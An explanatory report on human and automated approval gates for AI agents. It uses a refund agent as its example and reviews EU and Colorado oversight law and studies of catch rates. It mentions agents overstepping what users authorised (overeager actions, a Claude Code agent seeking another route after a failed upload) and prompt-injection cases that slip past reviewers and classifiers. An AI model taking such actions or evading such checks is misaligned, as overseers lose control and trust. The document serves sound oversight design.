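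Some gates use a language model to decide whether a call needs approval. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes an email agent that must get approval "after email is generated". A model checks the activity log to determine whether an email has been generated. The paper suggests fixed rules for clear cases and a model's judgement for ambiguous ones, but the email agent is an untested illustration. A refund limit needs no model, since ordinary code can check a refund of 640 against a limit of 100. A model might help to spot a reply that admits legal liability, which is hard to define in a rule, but the gate should hold the reply whenever the model's result is uncertain.

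While the gate holds the call, it should send the agent a message that a decision is pending. A bare error message could lead the agent to look for another route, as Claude Code did after its failed upload.

The manager can only judge what is on the screen. If it shows only "Resolve the complaint about order 118", the manager may approve in good faith a call that pays $6,400 or pays a stranger. The gate should display its own copy of the call and take the supporting facts directly from the retailer's systems: the price, the card that paid, any photo the customer sent and any earlier refunds. AWS would give the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions so far. The reasoning can reveal a misunderstanding, such as the agent mistaking a scratched table leg for a broken table. But a model hijacked by a fraudster will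 probably supply a plausible reason too, so the manager should be able to judge the call without it.

Sometimes the manager will want to change a request. In Cheng and colleagues' example log, the reviewer asks for a different event date, and the model rewrites the whole email. Nobody has approved the new email, and the model may have changed more than the date. The gate should treat the new email as a new call and start again from the first step.

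A call can also change between approval and payment. The agent might get approval for $640, read another message, and send the payment software a call for $940. To catch this, the gate can compute a fingerprint of the approved call, a short code that changes if any parameter changes. The payment software computes the fingerprint of the call it receives and pays only if the two match. The fingerprint doesn't detect changes outside the call. For example, a colleague might refund order 118 over the phone while the request is waiting, so the payment software also has to check, just before paying, that nobody has already refunded the order.

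Each approval should work only once. Suppose a $640 payment to a customer goes through, but the confirmation gets lost and the agent repeats the call. Without a safeguard, the customer is paid twice. The usual solution is to give every approval a unique number. If the payment software receives a number it has already used, it returns the earlier result without paying again.

Accountants have long had one person request a payment and another approve it, because somebody who can do both can steal without help. This rule is called separation of duties. An agent can break it if it works through the manager's account or can open the approval page, and an employee can break it by giving the agent a task and then approving the result. The email agent described by Cheng and colleagues sends its approval request to the "initiator", the person who set the task. This makes sense for an email, since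 the initiator knows best what it should say, but it wouldn't stop an employee from telling the refund agent to pay a friend and then approving the payment. The retailer's gate should reject approvals from whoever started the task, and no account that an agent can use should have approval rights.

The manager may be on holiday when the request arrives. AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if its gate has no timeout, and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. Automatic approval would be the worst default for refunds, because a fraudster could write in at night, when no manager is working. The retailer might give the first manager four working hours, then try a second, and cancel the call after two days. This protects the money but leaves the customer with a cracked table and no answer, so the gate should also put the complaint in an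 employee's queue when it cancels the call.

### Allow, ask or forbid

The policy has to sort calls into those the gate allows, those it sends to a person for approval and those it forbids, because a gate that held every call would delay even routine ones such as order lookups. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers: autonomous, notify and approve. In the notify tier, medium-risk actions go ahead and an operator is notified.

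"Impact" is a broad word for the retailer's purposes. It helps to consider separately how much damage a call could do, whether it reaches anyone outside the organisation, and how sensitive the data is. With invented thresholds, six of the agent's possible calls might come out like this:

| Tool call | Can the retailer undo it? | Possible damage | Who outside receives something? | Personal data | Gate's response |
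|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order 118 for the customer who placed it | It changes nothing | Very small | The model supplier | Item, price, payment method | Allow |
| Refund $40 to the card that paid | Only if the customer pays it back | $40 | The customer | Nothing new | Allow |
| Refund $640 to the card that paid | Only if the customer pays it back | $640 | The customer | Nothing new | Ask a manager |
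| Refund $640 to a different card | Probably not | $640 | Possibly a fraudster | A new card number | Forbid |
| Email the customer's name and photos to the table's manufacturer | No | A privacy complaint | Another company | Name and photos | Ask a manager |
| Upload last month's orders to a file-sharing site | No | A serious data breach | Potentially anyone | Thousands of customers' records | Forbid |

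The four factors don't combine well into a single score. The retailer is about as unlikely to recover $40 as $640, but it can afford to lose $40. The email to the manufacturer costs almost nothing, but nobody can recall the photos once they are sent, so a person needs to decide whether to send it. If the retailer averaged the factors, the email's low cost could outweigh the disclosure.

"Forbid" means no one can approve the call at this gate. A customer whose old card has expired may reasonably want the refund on a new one, and an employee can arrange that separately after checking the customer's identity. This rule is a backup, because the payment software already sends refunds only to the original card.

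A limit on single calls would miss a swindler who collects forty refunds of $15. To catch this, the gate can add up each customer's refunds over 30 days and require a manager's approval for any refund that would bring the total above $100. The seventh $15 refund would bring the total to $105, so the gate would hold it after a loss of $90. A swindler with forty customer accounts would still get through unless the gate also linked accounts that share a card or an address.

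The retailer can adjust its thresholds as it gains experience. Cheng and colleagues describe four stages, from agents that only advise people to agents that act within audited limits, and an agent moves up only when it has proved reliable. The retailer could start by requiring approval for every refund, then let the agent issue refunds under $100 without approval once managers had approved several hundred without a correction. Those approvals are evidence that the agent is reliable only if the managers read the requests before approving them.

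### Plans, samples and interruptions

Approving each call is only one way to involve a person. AWS's programming tool Kiro has a supervised mode, in which the user reviews each action before the tool applies it, and an autopilot mode with full autonomy. Several useful arrangements fall between these extremes.

A manager can approve the agent's whole plan before it starts, for example to look up order 118, refund $640 to the card that paid, and tell the customer. The manager makes one decision and can see how the steps combine. Reading a customer's file and writing to an outside address may each look harmless, but together they could leak the file. However, the agent makes its plan before it has read everything, and a hostile message in the order notes could divert it halfway through. Plan approval therefore only works if software compares each later call with the plan and sends any departure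 back to the manager. The plan also has to be specific, since "handle the complaint" could cover almost anything. Plan approval suits predictable jobs, such as sending one recall notice to 200 buyers of a faulty chair.

With sampling, the agent acts freely and a reviewer checks some of its work afterwards. If the retailer checks a random 5% of refunds, it has a 5% chance of examining any particular bad one. Over forty fraudulent refunds, the chance of examining at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and the reviewer still has to recognise the fraud. If the fraud continued, the first fraudulent refund examined would be the twentieth on average, by which time the swindler would have $300. Sampling is good at finding small errors that repeat, and no customer has to wait for it, but it is a poor defence against a single disastrous act.

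A person can also watch the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. This does little for refunds, since the money may leave within a second, but it works better on long jobs. If an agent is sending 10,000 mistaken emails steadily over an hour, someone who stops it after two minutes prevents about 97% of them. The retailer could give managers time to cancel refunds by queuing each one for an hour. However, if nobody checks the queue, the refund goes through, whereas a refund held for approval would stay unpaid.

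The retailer can combine these arrangements. It might review a sample of small refunds, require approval for large ones, and give the manager on duty a switch that turns off the refund tool.

### What the EU AI Act requires

If the retailer's agent starts deciding who may pay by instalments, it becomes a high-risk system, and the AI Act's rules on human oversight will apply to it from December 2027. Article 14 governs how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 governs how the deployer uses it.

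The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

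- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure

For the instalment agent, the provider might show a credit officer which facts counted most against an applicant, flag applications unlike those in the training data, and include a button that sends all new applications to staff.

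Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July amendments did not change this wording (see Eduverse's copy of the amended text). A clerk who isn't allowed to overrule the agent lacks authority, and a credit officer who has 300 applications to approve in one morning arguably lacks support, although the Act sets no maximum workload.

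The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, but leaves them free to organise their own staff. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Someone at the company therefore needs the power to stop the whole system as well as refuse individual decisions.

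Neither article sets a general requirement that a person approve each decision before it takes effect. Article 14 requires that people be able to override and stop the system, and for a modest risk, sampling or interruption might be enough. Its fifth paragraph supports this reading. For one kind of system, it requires human confirmation before anyone acts, "in addition" to the general measures. This would be redundant if every high-risk system already needed human approval before every action. Other laws may require more, as the GDPR does for some decisions made without human involvement.

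Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, the stadium may not turn the visitor away because of the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system must also be able to log who they were. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

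Recital 73 of the Act, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. This is weaker than separation of duties in accounting, because the guard who ran the search can supply one of the two confirmations. But the two must verify the match separately, so a supervisor who simply countersigns the guard's conclusion would not satisfy the rule.

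The EU AI Act doesn't always require a person to approve each decision, and such approval may not be enough to comply. A credit officer who approves every decision without understanding any of them is not overseeing the system effectively. AI governance specialists quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, caution that oversight doesn't solve every problem and depends on the overseer's training, authority and willingness to question the system. It is not yet clear how regulators will test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, predicts that methods will range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the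 person operating it would notice a bad decision in time.

### Colorado's right to human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets a person request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after a decision goes against them, if an automated system materially influenced it. The deployer must provide the opportunity for this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for some insurers and health-care organisations.

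For a review to be meaningful under Colorado law, the reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the system's output, so a manager who looks only at the agent's score and agrees with it has not carried out a meaningful review. The deployer must also give the reviewer enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. This definition describes what the reviewer does more concretely than Article 14.

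The law doesn't cover furniture refunds, but it probably covers instalment decisions. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) expressly counted instalment plans as a financial or lending service. If so, a shopper in Denver whom the agent refused an instalment plan could ask for a review.

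Under the same draft, the reviewer would, where feasible, be someone who had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had. The reviewer could not use automated decision tools. The company would suspend the adverse outcome where possible and answer within 45 days. One of the draft's examples was surprisingly lenient. A shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer only checks that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. That review would be sufficient under the draft, but this is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement that a reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

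*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, reports that the state attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026. The rules affect companies that hope to avoid the law by having a person make the final decision. If a tool scores or ranks a job applicant and the employer reviews the output before or while deciding, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time they had, and whether they were free to disagree.

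Business groups had opposed an October draft that applied the presumption if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and made a decision consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer can independently reach the same conclusion as a tool, so the presumption would apply to careful reviewers more often as tools improved. Crenshaw also warned that the draft would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

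The point about correlation is sound, since agreement alone can't show whether the reviewer thought or merely clicked. For the same reason, it is reasonable to ask the employer for other evidence, which it can collect much more easily than a rejected applicant can. A company may give up on reviews that earn it no automatic exemption, or it may run them more carefully so that it can rebut the presumption. The US government's personnel agency was more trusting, reasoning that an official's independent review keeps most hiring tools out of the high-impact category.

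California's rules also start on 1 January 2027, and they give more weight to human involvement before a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a tool only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A well-run approval gate could therefore take a hiring tool outside California's rules while Colorado's still applied.

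### Delay and blame

An action gate keeps authority with a named person. If the $640 refund turns out to be a mistake, the retailer can ask the manager who approved it what the screen showed and why the request seemed reasonable. A gate also delays irreversible actions, which allows time for new information, such as a bank's fraud warning or a second message from the customer. And it can block a bad decision even if nobody understands why the model made it.

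Approval gates can stall work. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 calls a day and a manager needs one minute to review each. Approving them all would take more than 33 hours, or the full working day of at least four people, and the retailer might as well handle the complaints by hand. If the policy sends only 5% of calls to a manager, the work falls to an hour and 40 minutes. AWS argues for tiered approval for the same reason. It also suggests an automated first check, so that people see only the ambiguous calls, and an alarm when the approval queue grows. No person reviews the calls that the gate allows automatically, but managers can spend their time on the calls that could hurt the retailer most.

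Critics also object that a gate can shift blame from the people who designed a system to the person who approved the request. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A manager who gets 40 seconds and a vague summary for each request will eventually approve a fraud, and the manager's name will be on the record. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who have to approve many harmless requests, increases this danger.

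Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human reviewers and give them training, authority and support. Colorado's August draft would have also protected reviewers from retaliation and from pressure by senior management. Neither covers the refund agent, so the retailer would have to adopt similar protections itself. It could hold the manager responsible for approving a call when the information on the screen showed it was plainly wrong, and hold the executive who accepted the gate's design responsible for the thresholds, the workload and any information missing from the screen.

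## How often human and automated reviewers catch harmful actions

A reviewer can err by approving a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false block rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. Neither rate is much use alone. For example, a manager who refuses every refund has a perfect catch rate but also blocks every harmless refund.

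A company can't tell from its approval log how often human or automated reviewers catch harmful actions. A 97% approval rate could mean that managers are careless or that 97% of the requests are fine. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which requests were harmful, and the simplest way to know is to deliberately add harmful requests to the ones being reviewed.

### A dangerous command in every session

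In August 2026 Anthropic published a study that tested whether people would approve dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no damage.

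Anthropic compared the testers with the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that decides whether an action may run. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

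| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. If the testers had done as well on the 116 commands that the classifier missed as they did overall, they would have blocked about 16 of them. They blocked 6, so those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

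The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, which could explain some of the fall. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

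The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to human reviewers in general, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated should also be more careful than usual. Anthropic has the same commercial interest in this result as in the prompt injection results, which it published in the same announcement. It gave no false block rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The classifier is very probably the better reviewer for routine prompts in the middle of a coding job.

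It's less clear how far the result extends beyond coding. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans, but the published data came only from Claude Code.

### What users do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse it. Users probably have an opinion about a plan for their project, while a permission prompt may show a line of code they have to decipher. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a user can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work differently.

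By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle file systems, found that weak user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody files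 a report when an unread approval turns out to be harmless.

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

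Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving every step to watching the work and intervening. That is plausible, but most interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. The study didn't measure whether anyone interrupted in time to prevent damage.

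Anthropic argues from the same data that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the catch rates in its later experiment support it, at least for coding, where users can often test the result and undo mistakes.

### How the automated reviewer decides

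Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design of the classifier and gives test results from March 2026. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files and edit those inside the user's project, so these calls never reach the classifier. Most other calls, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go through up to two stages:

1. A language model gives a one-word answer, block or allow, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is allow, the action runs.
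2. If the answer is block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier tool calls because they may contain a prompt injection. But without this information, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel a particular job, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

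When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in. The agent therefore usually needs only one more attempt after a false block, which is much less disruptive than stopping the whole task.

The March tests used three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | What the figure measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
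|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but makes the classifier miss more overeager actions. The 17% is uncertain because it represents about nine of only 52 examples, and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set contains no overeager actions that everybody overlooked.

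In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

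This weakness would matter more for the furniture retailer. Claude Code's user is normally entitled to give it orders, so the classifier can look for authorisation in the user's messages. The refund agent gets its messages from customers, some of whom are fraudsters. A classifier copied from Claude Code might accept "I was promised a full refund" as permission. The retailer would have to base the check on its own refund policy and order records.

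When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be false alarms even if the false block rate is low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful. At the March rates, the classifier would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless calls, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. If the retailer sent every block to a manager, the manager would soon learn that most are false alarms, and approval fatigue could return.

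Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks its classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier. Part of that test used attacks that Apollo had held back, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples. An attacker who keeps trying new methods may still do far better, as Rehberger did against auto mode later in August.

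Anthropic wrote in its account of the design that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to check changes to such infrastructure themselves. This advice fits the experiment only if users review carefully, since the testers who clicked through their prompts would have given a production database little protection.

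### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also analysed real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

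Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work or may have been newer to the tool. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often sessions in each mode were flagged. Auto mode would look worse if the safety systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions and the systems flagged 1,000 manual and 3,000 automatic ones, the published rates would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones. The result is compatible with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence for that than the experiment.

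### Independent experiments on agent approval

People do better in some other experiments, and the differences help to explain when human review works. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and 7 went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

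Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. In another group, a model screened the actions first. It let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the participant. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Even so, a permission policy that consists mostly of "ask" leaves the decisions to the same distracted person.

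The gap between roughly 60% here and 13.6% in Anthropic's study is unsurprising. Yan's participants saw 18 plainly worded approval requests, more than a third of them for actions they hadn't asked for, and their only task for about 11 minutes was to supervise the assistant. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many prompts while working on something else. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were also harmless enough for a sensible person to accept. Of the participants who had to approve or reject each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action raises the group's catch rate to about 68%.

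Whether reviewers catch a harmful action also depends on the information on their screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks normal because the tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The reviewer can see the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

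The researchers showed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, to each of 80 volunteers. Twenty people used each of four approval screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False block rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact parameters as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
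| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to have helped people catch unsafe requests, though it also made them slower and a little more likely to refuse harmless ones. The benefit of arranging the facts is less certain. The consequence screen's adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from nearly 20 points better to 4 points worse. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half the requests they judged were attacks, so a company should expect lower catch rates in normal work. The table still supports the advice to show a manager the order, the card and the earlier refunds instead of a one-line summary.

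People may not notice that their attention has slipped. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. They often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread the evidence of the defect. Participants readily spotted code that failed visibly, which suggests that people look closely once something has obviously gone wrong.

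### Automation bias in hiring and medicine

In hiring and medicine, the AI usually makes a recommendation and a person decides. Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect even an alert reviewer's first decision of the day.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) ran an experiment with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified: two were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified résumés were about equally good, and used names and memberships to indicate race.

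Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. The researchers then added simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. For high-status jobs, when the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted their choices towards them.

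Because the qualified candidates were equally good, participants could use the AI's advice to break the tie without choosing anyone worse. The effect would probably be smaller if the AI recommended someone clearly worse. But close calls are common in hiring, and bias is hardest to see in them. A shortlist with two white candidates and one Black candidate looks unremarkable, so a recruiter could approve every list without noticing that the company discriminated overall. An employer can detect this pattern only by comparing selection rates across many decisions, as the old bias audits do.

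Professionals also seem to follow biased AI advice. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants in that group followed its advice as often as those with the fair AI followed theirs.

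The participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and the discriminatory AI was somewhat more accurate in the researchers' tests, so participants may have followed it deliberately. In later interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A warning about bias doesn't help much if reviewers earn more by ignoring it. The researchers work for the European Commission's research centre. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from their study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination, though the AI Act relies on oversight as one of its safeguards.

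*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

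Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the other three cases was about 23 points. The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make the physicians reliable at spotting the AI's errors. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better without it.

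In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians again received recommendations with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of showing general accuracy from that of the case ratings, but it suggests that automated reviewers can help by showing people which cases to check more closely.

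Other medical results are less alarming. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 cases (57%). Doctors who had not seen the AI's suggestion reached that diagnosis 40% of the time, so the AI doesn't explain all of the agreement, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice. Specialists who can judge the evidence themselves may be much better reviewers than people who have to rely on the system.

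### When a gate pays for itself

Whether a given catch rate is good enough depends on what the reviewer could prevent and what the review costs. A gate pays for itself when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that a call is harmful, q is the catch rate, L is the loss from a harmful call, and c is the cost of reviewing one call, including the cost of harmless work that the reviewer wrongly blocks.

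Take the furniture retailer's refunds above $100, with some invented figures. One in 200 is fraudulent, so p is 0.005, and each fraud costs $640. Without a gate, the retailer loses an average of $3.20 per refund. A manager needs a minute for each review, which costs $0.40. The manager also wrongly blocks 2% of good refunds, and each of these costs $5 in extra work and annoyed customers, adding $0.10. The classifier costs one cent to run and, at a false block rate of 0.4%, another two cents in blocked refunds. Using the catch rates from Anthropic's August study gives:

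| Reviewer | Catch rate (q) | Loss prevented per refund | Cost per refund (c) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, early in a session | 17% | $0.54 | $0.50 | Barely |
| Manager, on average | 13.6% | $0.44 | $0.50 | No |
| Manager, after 50 prompts | 5% | $0.16 | $0.50 | No |
| Classifier | 89% | $2.85 | $0.03 | Yes |
| Manager added to the classifier | 0.6% more | $0.02 | $0.50 more | No |

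Fatigue alone makes an approval step that barely covers its cost lose money. Once a manager has seen 50 prompts, at least one refund in 64 would have to be fraudulent for the review to cover its cost. These catch rates come from coding, so the retailer shouldn't expect its managers to match them, but the calculation shows which numbers it needs to find out.

The retailer can improve the result by asking managers to review fewer refunds. If simple rules can pick out the riskiest tenth of these refunds, and that tenth contains all the fraud, one in 20 of the refunds held for review is fraudulent. Even a manager who catches only 5% of the fraud then prevents an average loss of $1.60 per review, and each review costs $0.50. Managers should also be less tired with a tenth of the requests, and if they catch 17%, each review prevents an average loss of $5.44. The benefit would be smaller if the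 rules missed some of the fraud, since nobody would review those refunds.

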